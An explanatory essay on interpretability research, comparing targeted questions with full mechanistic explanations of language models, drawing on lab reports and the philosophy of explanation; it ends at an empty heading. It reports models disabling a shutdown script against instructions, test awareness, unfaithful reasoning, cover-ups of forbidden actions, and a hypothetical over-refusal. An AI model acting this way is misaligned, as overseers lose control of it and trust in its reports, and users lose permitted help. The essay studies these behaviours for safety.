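# Asking Targeted Questions of an AI Model Instead of Seeking a Full Explanation

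## What is a targeted question, and how does it differ from a full explanation?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out why AI models produce the outputs they do. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, uses to compose an answer. Developers choose a design and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well and performs the other tasks they care about. The finished model may work very well without its developers knowing how.

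Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to explain. Some seek a full explanation, which would describe all of a model's mechanisms so that they could answer any question about it. Others start with a targeted question, which is a specific question about one model or behaviour, and use whatever tool answers it.

An investigation at Google DeepMind illustrates the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems at a computer's command line, running a command to fetch each one. A message warned that the next such command would lead to a shutdown, with problems still left to do. The model could disable the shutdown script, which was on the same computer, and it sometimes did, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to let the shutdown happen.

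To fully explain why the model disabled the script, researchers would have to break the model into parts and work out what each part does and how the parts interact. No such account exists for a model of Gemini's size. The DeepMind team asked a narrower question, which was whether the model had acted to preserve itself or had received two conflicting orders. The team read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, which pointed to conflicting orders, and then added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the model then complied every time. The team ended its investigation there, with almost all of Gemini's mechanisms still unexplained.

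### Looking inside a model

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through a series of layers, and uses the final numbers to choose the next word. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with the input.

Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, stressed that the arithmetic is visible but nobody knows what it means. Researchers can also rerun a model under identical conditions with a single change, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Most interpretability tools work either by reading the numbers or by changing something in the model's computation and observing the effect.

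At any one layer, the activations for a word form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts that share a property often shift the point the same way. Suppose researchers run a model on a prompt like "you're in a test" and then on one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtract the second list of activations from the first. The difference is a direction in that space, and the distance of new activations along it roughly measures how strongly the model represents its situation as a test. The example comes from Nanda's 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which describes work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

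A feature is what a direction stands for, a property that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. They find good support for the claim that models represent some concepts as directions. The stronger claim that models represent all concepts this way has turned out to be false for some models.

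Researchers can test whether a model's activations carry a given piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. For example, they might run the model on true and false statements, record the activations, and train the probe to predict which statements are true. If the probe also succeeds on new statements, the activations carry the information. The model may still not use it, because a probe detects a correlation, which Sharkey and colleagues warn against treating as causation.

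Steering gives more direct evidence about causes. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model runs, and observe how its behaviour changes. If subtracting the "test" direction makes a model behave worse, its good behaviour probably depended in part on signs that someone was testing it.

Activation patching also interferes with a running model, by copying activations from one run into another. In Nanda's example, researchers ask a model what sport Michael Jordan plays, then what sport Babe Ruth plays. During the Babe Ruth run, they overwrite one chunk of the model's activations with those from the Michael Jordan run. If the answer switches from baseball to basketball, that chunk carries the knowledge. Repeating this chunk by chunk shows where the difference between the two answers arises.

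Unlike probes and steering, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to know beforehand which concept they are looking for. Early researchers found that many of a network's neurons, its individual units, seemed to do unrelated jobs, which made it hard to find unknown features by inspecting neurons one at a time. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs the first network's activations as a sum of only a few dictionary entries at a time. Researchers then look at which texts activate an entry and name it. The reconstruction is never exact, and it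 leaves out some of what the model computes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata disputes the premise that neurons are mixed and argues that most are legible as they stand.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a given behaviour. It usually covers only one behaviour, so a full explanation would require circuits for everything the model does and an account of how they affect one another.

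All of these are white-box methods, because they use the model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Examples include changing a prompt to see how the answer changes and reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. The chain of thought is convenient, but it can mislead. Nanda described to Wiblin an experiment in which researchers asked models whether magnesium or aluminium has the larger atomic number, then asked again with the order of the elements reversed. Sometimes the two answers contradicted each other. Each came with a plausible chain of thought that didn't mention the word order, even though the order had caused the difference.

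Google DeepMind now holds that rigour comes from trying to prove a hypothesis wrong and combining several kinds of evidence. It used to see white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, as the serious ones, but now thinks that both white-box and black-box methods provide evidence and can mislead. In the shutdown case, the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. It found its hypothesis in the chain of thought, but based its answer on what happened when it changed the prompt.

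### The parts of a targeted question

A targeted question specifies a model, a behaviour, a contrast, and a result that would count as an answer. "Is Gemini safe?" specifies only the model. "Why does Gemini 2.5 Pro disable the shutdown script?" adds a behaviour but still leaves open what would count as an answer. The unfinished maths problems and the model's permission to edit the file are both part of the reason, so either could be given as an answer.

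The contrast removes that looseness because each alternative predicts something different. In the shutdown case, the alternatives were self-preservation and conflicting orders. If conflicting orders drive the behaviour, settling the conflict should end it. If the model is protecting itself, a threat to its existence should bring the behaviour out, however clear the orders are. Nanda told Wiblin that the team also tested this second prediction. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that the operators would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one, and asked it to allow this. The model allowed it. Together, the two results are strong evidence against self-preservation as the cause in this set-up.

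They answer the question only for Gemini, so the question needs to name the model. Palisade, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even after the same clarification. Google DeepMind speculated that models trained so heavily on coding tasks may treat a script they can disable as another puzzle to solve.

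Finding a result that separates the alternatives can be hard. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a research group that altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change seemed to go deep, because the model gave train directions to Rome when someone asked how to get to the tower. The researchers might have replaced the stored fact, or they might have left it in place and added a much stronger one that overrode it, and the directions fit both explanations equally well. Later work found a question that tells the two apart. Given the prompt "I love the Eiffel Tower. What city was Barack Obama born in?", the model would answer Rome, which it would have no reason to do if the stored fact had simply changed. The difference matters in practice because a developer who wants to remove knowledge of bioweapons from a model needs to know whether the knowledge is gone or only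 suppressed.

A full explanation would, in principle, make this care over wording unnecessary, because it would already answer any contrast someone thought of later. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals with it. Some goals seem to require a full explanation. For example, a developer who wants to prove that a model will never deceive anyone has to cover every situation the model could meet. In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), Google DeepMind sets itself the narrower task of determining whether a model that planted a security flaw in important code was scheming or confused. The post describes this as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", since investigators need only enough evidence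 for one hypothesis about one incident.

In their review, Sharkey and colleagues make a related distinction between reverse engineering and what they call concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into components, propose what each one does, and test the proposals. Concept-based work starts with a concept that researchers have chosen, such as deception, and looks for the components that correspond to it. Asking a targeted question is more like the concept-based approach, because in both a person decides at the start what to look for. But a targeted question need not be about components, and answering it may even require some reverse engineering if no easier method works.

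"Targeted" is also easy to confuse with "local", but a targeted question can be local or global. Interpretability researchers call an explanation local when it concerns a single output and global when it concerns how a model handles a whole class of cases. Many older methods were local. They took one decision, such as the label a model gave a photograph, and marked the parts of the input that had mattered most. "Why did Gemini disable the script in this run?" is a local question. "Does Gemini 2.5 Pro disable the script less often when the prompt settles which order comes first?" is a global one, which the DeepMind team answered with its prompt experiments. A local explanation can also be untargeted. Someone could try to trace every calculation behind a single word of output, with no contrast in mind and no way to tell which of the millions of steps mattered.

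### From reverse engineering to chosen problems

Early interpretability researchers wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the blogger testingthewaters (2026), quotes their comparison as the field's original motivation. Researchers hoped that such a translation would explain known safety problems and perhaps reveal those of models that did not exist yet. Starting with the network rather than with human ideas about it made sense because models often solve problems in ways people would not expect. Some image models, for example, identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wrote of the "tantalizing possibility"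 that researchers might understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

Complaints that the work was of little use also began early. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, surveyed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and called the state of the field "largely unproductive". They objected mainly that researchers kept mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. For example, a researcher might decide that a picture of what excites a neuron looked like a dog, and conclude that the neuron detected dogs. Papers also tended to highlight the cases where a method had worked best, often in very small models. The survey asked for tools that help engineers find and fix faults, and favoured testing each tool directly by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the tool helps a person find it. Räuker and colleagues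 did not want to end exploratory research, and they thought reverse engineering was a potentially very valuable goal.

Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, took the argument further in *EIS II* (2023), part of a series of essays on interpretability for engineers. Casper's parable starts from a real failure in 2015, when Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. Alice, an expert in neural networks, identifies the neurons and weights involved and publishes a detailed account of the mechanism with five kinds of evidence. Another researcher edits the model as Alice's account suggests, and the model begins to label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices that it contains very few Black people, and suggests adding more. That mostly fixes the problem. The story is weak evidence, because Casper decided who would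 succeed, and a reader commented that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop its software from labelling anything a gorilla. But it illustrates Casper's view that interpretability is a means to an end, and that an explanation of a mechanism should compete on equal terms with every other way of reaching that end.

A Google DeepMind team adopted much the same standard on 1 December 2025, when Nanda and seven colleagues announced that the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. Nanda had been moving in that direction for some time. By that summer, Nanda thought interpretability had a high chance of helping safety a moderate amount, after earlier seeing a low chance of an enormous benefit.

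One of the team's reasons was that behaviours safety researchers had long only theorised about had begun to appear in real systems, where they could be studied. The team's main example was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers at Anthropic had partly suppressed it by steering the model's activations. The steering direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced a better one.

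Disappointing results were another reason. The approximation error of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made the results harder to interpret. Current models also produce long chains of thought, use software tools repeatedly, and choose each word partly at random, so there is far more computation to trace than in a single pass through the network. Much of Google DeepMind's 2024 research went into making sparse autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately. The team said it could not tell what a given improvement in accuracy was good for, and that it learned much more once it turned to proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track progress towards a goal nobody can test directly yet.

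The team also considered timing. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will arrive in two to five years.

A full explanation may still be possible, and the Google DeepMind team does not claim otherwise. The evidence on sparse autoencoders concerns only one family of methods. The team calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and argues only that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere.

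Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. Its main focus had been a long-term programme to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but its priorities have moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Lindsey favors targeted questions more because people need answers to them than because the search for full explanations has been disappointing. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone has to find out why and explain it publicly. Such investigations often depend on targeted questions, such as what the model was "thinking" when it acted or which features of the situation drove its decision. Developers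 also need to anticipate how their training will affect a model's alignment, meaning how closely its aims and behavior match what they intended.

Lindsey's other concern is that black-box methods are getting weaker. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the shutdown investigation, DeepMind's team could start from the chain of thought because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reasons down. If a model doesn't write out its reasoning, investigators asking the same question may have to look for hypotheses in its activations, so they may still need white-box tools even when their questions are narrow.

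Both laboratories still do some basic science. Google DeepMind lists a "basic science of AI psychology" among its research areas and wants to know whether models have anything like goals, beliefs or intentions. Its team members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but agree that part of the field should do it. Anthropic continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training alongside its safety work, and Lindsey describes new projects that study a model's cognition at several levels of abstraction.

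## Does every explanation need a question?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned to targeted questions mainly for practical reasons. Philosophers of science have a more basic argument, which would hold even if researchers had unlimited time. They argue that an explanation is an answer to a question, so nobody can judge whether it is good without knowing the question.

The best-known version comes from Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980). Earlier philosophers had mostly treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. In one influential account, a theory explains a fact if the fact follows logically from the theory's laws and a description of the circumstances. Van Fraassen argued that the context in which someone asks also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats his example of a warped electrical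 conductor. Someone who asks why it is warped may want to know why this conductor warped when another didn't, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. They may want to know the cause, or what purpose the warped shape serves in a power station.

Van Fraassen defined a why-question by three parts. The topic is the fact that puzzles the questioner. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, including the topic. The relevance relation is the kind of reason that would count as an answer, such as a cause, a motive or a function. If a father asks his son why the porch light is on, he wants an answer like "because we're expecting company", and it would be impudent for the son to reply "because the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb". But if the two of them are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, the answer about the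 switch is the right one.

A question is a triple (P, X, R), where P is the fact to be explained, X is a set containing P and its alternatives, and R specifies the kind of reason wanted. An answer has the form "P, rather than the rest of X, because A". It counts as an answer if P is true, every other member of X is false, A is true, and A is the kind of reason that R specifies. A why-question is therefore mistaken if another member of X is also true. For example, if a model refused a request and also gave a warning, nobody can explain why it refused rather than giving a warning.

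An answer can meet all these conditions and still be poor. Van Fraassen proposed judging answers by how likely A is to be true, how strongly A favours P over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes A redundant. In one of his examples of redundancy, a university admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied more often to the departments that admitted few people. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so "She applied to history" explains her rejection better than "She is a woman". Van Fraassen had no formula for combining the three standards and was less confident of this part of the theory than of the rest.

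### How people ask why

Psychologists have found that people ask for explanations in much the way van Fraassen described. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. Its main finding was that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, though they often leave the alternative unsaid. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. People also pick out one or two causes from a huge number, find causes more satisfying than statistics, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

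Changing the foil can turn a good answer into a bad one. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do either.

Miller also imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders by a few features. It labels a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" because the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. Leg count can't explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly", because flies also have six legs. Eye count can, because in Miller's simplified table a beetle has two eyes and a fly has five. Explaining the label "beetle" without a foil would require going through every feature the program uses. Miller's follow-up paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), uses a general rule for such cases, that an explanation should cite a cause of the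 fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's failure to occur. The explanation can leave out whatever the two histories share, so an investigator can answer completely without knowing all the causes.

For targeted interpretability, that saving matters more than the psychology. Miller's review is about everyday explanations, mostly for people who are not experts, and researchers may need a different kind of answer from the one people find natural. Not everyone agrees that every question has a foil, either. Miller reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber recognise "plain fact" questions, which people usually ask out of curiosity and which call for an unbroken chain of causes. A researcher who wonders how a language model adds two numbers may be asking one of these. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) summarises a review in which John Worrall argued that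 the contrastive approach does not apply to scientific explanation and complicates the logic for no good reason. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) includes a milder objection from David-Hillel Ruben, who argued that even if causal explanations always involve a contrast, the older theories can handle it.

These critics give good reason to doubt that every explanation needs a contrast, but they don't show that an explanation can exist without a question, because a question about a plain fact is still a question.

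### One refusal, three questions

Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a user which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. The user, who only wants to avoid an accident, asks why. The question could mean at least three things.

Perhaps the model had just answered a similar request, about which cleaning products to store in separate cupboards, and the user wonders why it refused only one of the two. A general caution about household chemicals can't be the reason, because both requests were about household chemicals. To find the reason, researchers can turn one prompt into the other, one phrase at a time, and see when the refusal starts. If it starts when the words "toxic gas" are added and stops when they are removed, that phrase explains the difference. With access to the model's internals, researchers could also use activation patching to find where in the network the two runs diverge.

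The user might instead wonder why the model refused rather than answering with a warning. "Because it mentioned toxic gas" doesn't answer that question, for the same reason that the heat didn't explain Elizabeth's choice of the door. Suppose that on ordinary requests the model refuses 5% of the time, answers with a warning 5% of the time, and answers plainly the other 90%. On requests that mention toxic gas, it refuses 45% of the time, warns 45% of the time, and answers plainly 10% of the time. Mentioning toxic gas raises the odds of a refusal against a plain answer from 1:18 to 9:2. But the odds of a refusal against a warning are even in both cases, so on van Fraassen's standard the phrase doesn't favour a refusal over a warning.

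Researchers would need different data here. They might collect other requests that the model treated as dangerous but answered with a warning, and look at the developer's instructions and the model's training examples. They might find that the training examples on chemicals contained many refusals and hardly any careful answers. They could test whether this caused the refusals by training a copy of the model on some careful answers and seeing whether it starts to answer with a warning instead of refusing.

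The user may also have noticed that another company's model answered the question. The wording can't explain the difference, because both models received the same words. Researchers should first give both models the same instructions and ask each of them many times, to check whether a hidden instruction or chance caused the difference. If the difference persists, it probably comes from how the companies trained their models, which researchers couldn't discover by studying the first model alone. One company may have trained its model to refuse whole categories of request, while the other trained its model to respond based on how the user was likely to use the answer.

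Van Bouwel and Weber's classification of contrasts fits these cases. The question of why the model refused rather than warned involves a contrast between two properties of one thing, while the other two questions involve contrasts between different things, either two requests or two models. Van Bouwel and Weber also describe contrasts over time. If a user asked why the model refuses a request today that it answered last month, researchers would look at the latest update.

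All of these answers could be true at once. Van Fraassen borrowed an example from Norwood Russell Hanson, another philosopher of science, about a death on the road. The physician attributes it to haemorrhage, the barrister to a negligent driver, the carriage-builder to a defective brake and the town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right, but each holds fixed something that another varies. The planner takes the faulty brake as given and says the accident could have been avoided if the driver had been able to see round the corner, whereas the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given. The answers about the refusal differ in the same way, and they matter to different people. A user can reword the request or go to another company, while the developer can change the training.

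### The argument in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers came to a similar view after noticing that their colleagues used "interpretable" to mean many different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) found that researchers sought interpretability so that people could trust a model, learn about causes in the world, know whether the model would work in new conditions, get useful information from it, or check that its decisions were fair. An explanation that serves one of these aims may not serve another. Lipton discusses a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. This was reassuring to someone asking whether the model had learned its data well, but alarming to someone asking whether to use it to decide who gets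 treated first, because patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept them alive.

Lipton also separates transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from after-the-fact explanations, which may be informative without describing the mechanism. People often give useful explanations of the second kind for their decisions, though nobody can trace the workings of their brains.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need an explanation when they can't fully specify the problem. People don't need one from software that sorts mail by postal code, because its mistakes do little harm, or from a system for avoiding aircraft collisions, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in practice. But nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or write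 down everything that would make a loan decision unfair. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, because an engineer can quantify uncertainty about a missile's position but can't quantify a consideration that nobody thought to include.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels at which to evaluate an explanation. At the first and most demanding, people use the explanation to do the real task. For example, doctors use explanations to make diagnoses, and researchers count how many errors the doctors catch. The second level uses a simplified version of the task that keeps its essence. Volunteers might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output. The third level involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for quality, such as how few features the explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this third level suits methods that have already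 been shown to work with people. Google DeepMind had trouble saying what more accurate sparse autoencoders were good for, which is what one would expect when nobody has tied a measure of this kind to a task.

Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, go further and propose that questions should define the whole field. Astrophysics, they point out, is the study of what stars are made of and not the study of spectroscopes. They sort questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the refusal shows how the levels differ:

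- Do requests that mention toxic gas get more refusals? Researchers can answer this by observing the model.
- What happens if someone adds the phrase to a request? This requires an experiment.
- Would the model have answered this particular request if the phrase had been missing? This requires a causal account good enough to rerun one case with a single change.

The levels are useful because an answer at one level doesn't answer the question at the next. A probe, for instance, gives an answer at the first level, while researchers often want one at the second. But the paper offers a hypothetical framework with no experiments, so it gives no evidence that a field organised by questions would make faster progress than one organised by tools.

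Some evidence suggests that different groups want different explanations. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, collected more than 14,000 papers, used a language model to pick out about 2,000 relevant ones, and compared the methods in those papers. Researchers outside language processing rarely used explanations of a model's internal components. A regulator, for example, may need to know only whether a model performs equally well for two groups of people. Still, the counts measure what people use, which may differ from what they need. Calderon and Reichart suspect that the most popular methods outside the field are popular partly because their software is easy to use.

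Philosophers of AI have included this dependence on the audience in their definitions of explainability. In a 2022 paper on medical AI, Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson call their view explanatory pragmatism. They hold that a system is explainable to a particular audience, for a particular purpose, to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the right conclusions. The same system could therefore be explainable to a programmer but not to a doctor.

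One worry is that this makes any explanation good as long as it pleases the listener. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) accepts that a rough account of evolution may help a small child more than a perfectly correct one. But it points out that if the only aim were to make doctors trust an AI's diagnoses, hypnosis would be enough. It proposes looking for standards that take the audience into account without depending on anyone's feelings. Interpretability researchers have particular reason to want such standards, since a plausible chain of thought can leave out the real cause, as in the magnesium and aluminium experiment.

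### What would a complete mechanism answer?

The strongest challenge to asking targeted questions is that a full explanation might answer every question at once. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is optimistic that researchers can understand neural networks because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Potts notes that biologists study harder systems and are not discouraged. If researchers overcame the practical obstacles and worked out the whole mechanism of the chatbot that refused, would they still need to ask anything?

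When a model refuses a request, researchers already have, in one sense, a complete record of the steps that led to the refusal, but they can't tell from it why the model refused. A full explanation would be far better because it would describe those steps in terms people understand. But researchers would still have to know whether the user was comparing two requests or two responses before they knew which part of the explanation to consult. Van Fraassen considered the extreme case of a being who knows everything. It would have the information to answer any question, but if it had no particular interests, no why-question would arise for it, and van Fraassen denied that the information by itself was an explanation.

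That is partly a dispute over the word "explanation". Someone could reasonably call the complete account an explanation and say that users merely look things up in it. Either way, it would be very valuable. People would still need to ask questions, but many would be easy to answer, including ones that nobody had thought of when researchers wrote the account. Others would remain hard, because a complete account of one model doesn't cover the other company's model or show which training examples produced the mechanisms it describes.

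The opposite challenge is that if explanations depend on questions, and questions depend on people's interests, then perhaps anything can explain anything. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued against van Fraassen that nothing in his formal theory limits the relevance relation, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the natural reply that accepted science rules out astral influence. But it adds that the theory then offers little guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

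Van Fraassen thought that our interests can even reverse which fact explains which. Normally a tower's height explains the length of its shadow. In a story he wrote, a man builds a tower to exactly the height at which its shadow will cover a certain terrace at sunset, so the shadow seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon objected that the man's desire for such a shadow explains the height, and that the desire came before the tower. Changing the question introduced a different cause but did not reverse the direction of causation.

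I find their reply convincing, and it suggests where interests belong.

People's interests determine which contrast they want explained and what kind of reason they are looking for. Once those are fixed, the answer depends on the facts, whoever is asking. For example, if researchers delete "toxic gas" from the request and the model still refuses every time, the phrase doesn't explain why the model treats this request differently from the one about cupboards.

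The encyclopedia distinguishes two meanings of "pragmatic". A theory of explanation can be pragmatic because it ties explanation to useful goals such as prediction and control, or because it makes explanation depend on the psychology and circumstances of the people involved. Google DeepMind's "pragmatic vision" is pragmatic in the first sense, so its researchers can require explanations to be useful without agreeing with van Fraassen about the tower.

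So the philosophical argument supports only a modest rule, that anyone who explains a model should say what question the explanation answers, and anyone who measures the quality of explanations should say for what purpose. Researchers might still do better to build a general account first and then use it to answer their questions, rather than work on one question at a time. The AI pioneer Allen Newell complained in 1973 that psychologists' answers to separate questions were not adding up to a theory. The choice depends on how much work a general account would take, how far the answer to one question helps with the next, and how often the important question is one that nobody has thought to ask. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations because they can't list everything that might go wrong. If that's right, people can't list all the questions in advance either.

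## How far have attempts to explain a whole model got?

Researchers have been trying for years to build general accounts of neural networks, and their work gives some evidence of how much effort a full account would take. They have partly explained some behaviours of real language models, and have more or less fully explained a few very small networks. Nobody has fully explained a language model that people use.

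In the best-known early attempt, published in 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model predicts "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang's team traced the prediction to a circuit of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

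GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the circuit for this one behavior uses more than two dozen of them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, points out that each head consists of 64 channels and that the explanation leaves out the MLP layers. These layers of neurons alternate with the attention layers and, in GPT-2, hold about twice as many parameters.

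### Why the work is slow

Part of the difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has numbers to hold them. Two numbers can hold three features if the network gives each feature a direction in the plane and spaces the directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the reading along its direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −1/2. Many networks turn negative values into zero, which leaves only the first feature's reading. When two features are active at once, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. The arrangement works as long as features rarely occur together, but neither number means anything on its own.

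Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and turned to sparse autoencoders. *Towards Monosemanticity* used one to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which represented things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

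An autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of the activations, and this remainder is another long list of unlabeled numbers. Researchers who leave it out are explaining a slightly different model. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its researchers replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

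Researchers who keep the remainder recover the model's original behaviour, but leave part of its cause undescribed. This matters because the autoencoders seem to miss things the model uses, not just random noise. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that their reconstructions changed a model's predictions considerably more than random errors of the same size did.

Describing activations as a sum of features also assumes that adding two directions gives the model both concepts, and that more of one direction means more of the same concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) found exceptions to both. One direction that Hewitt trained steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Two others each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that a label that fits a direction at one strength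 may be wrong at another, but not how often this happens with a model's own features, because Hewitt trained the directions to behave this way.

Another problem is self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for a disabled one. When Wang's team disabled the heads that normally copy the name in GPT-2, heads that had contributed little before began to copy it instead. If a head adds three points in favour of "Mary", and removing it causes other heads to add two more, the total drops by only one point, so the head looks a third as important as it was.

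Removing several heads at once can expose the backups, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 possible groups of three. A reader's comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that being certain of an answer about even one behaviour requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires knowing the whole model. The commenter had once hoped that looser arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic partly because of self-repair.

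The GPT-2 task also takes only one pass through the network, because the answer is one word. A long chain of thought, whose words are chosen partly at random, is harder to explain. Suppose a model begins a maths problem with algebra 60% of the time and with trial and error 40%. A circuit could explain those percentages, but not why the model began with algebra on a particular occasion, because that depended on a random number. Every later word depends on that choice. If the model also runs a program or searches the web, some of the causes of its answer lie outside the network.

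### Models built to have simple circuits

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get around superposition by changing the model. In November 2025 they described weight-sparse transformers, language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, which leaves fewer paths to trace.

The new circuits are far smaller than the one in GPT-2, which has two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, half a dozen attention channels and neurons are enough to explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and a day's work is often enough to understand one of the new circuits fully.

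Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test of whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it accounts for the behaviour. The researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages and check whether the model can still do the task. The strictness of the test depends on which texts they average over. In the GPT-2 task, an average over sentences about Mary, John and similar pairs would still carry the information that the next word should be a name, so the rest of the model could still contribute to the answer. Gao's team averaged over the whole range of text that the model had trained on, which removes most of that information.

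The essay concedes that the averaging test is weaker than causal scrubbing, in which researchers also replace activations inside the circuit with activations from other texts, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. It also reports that all existing interpretability methods score exactly zero on the strongest tests its author and colleagues can devise, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones.

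Gao's team built new models rather than explaining existing ones, though the essay's author guesses that the techniques could extend to those. Neurons picked at random from a weight-sparse model are much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits. The approach also can't scale to the largest models by itself. The author's next goal is an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

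### Are neurons readable after all?

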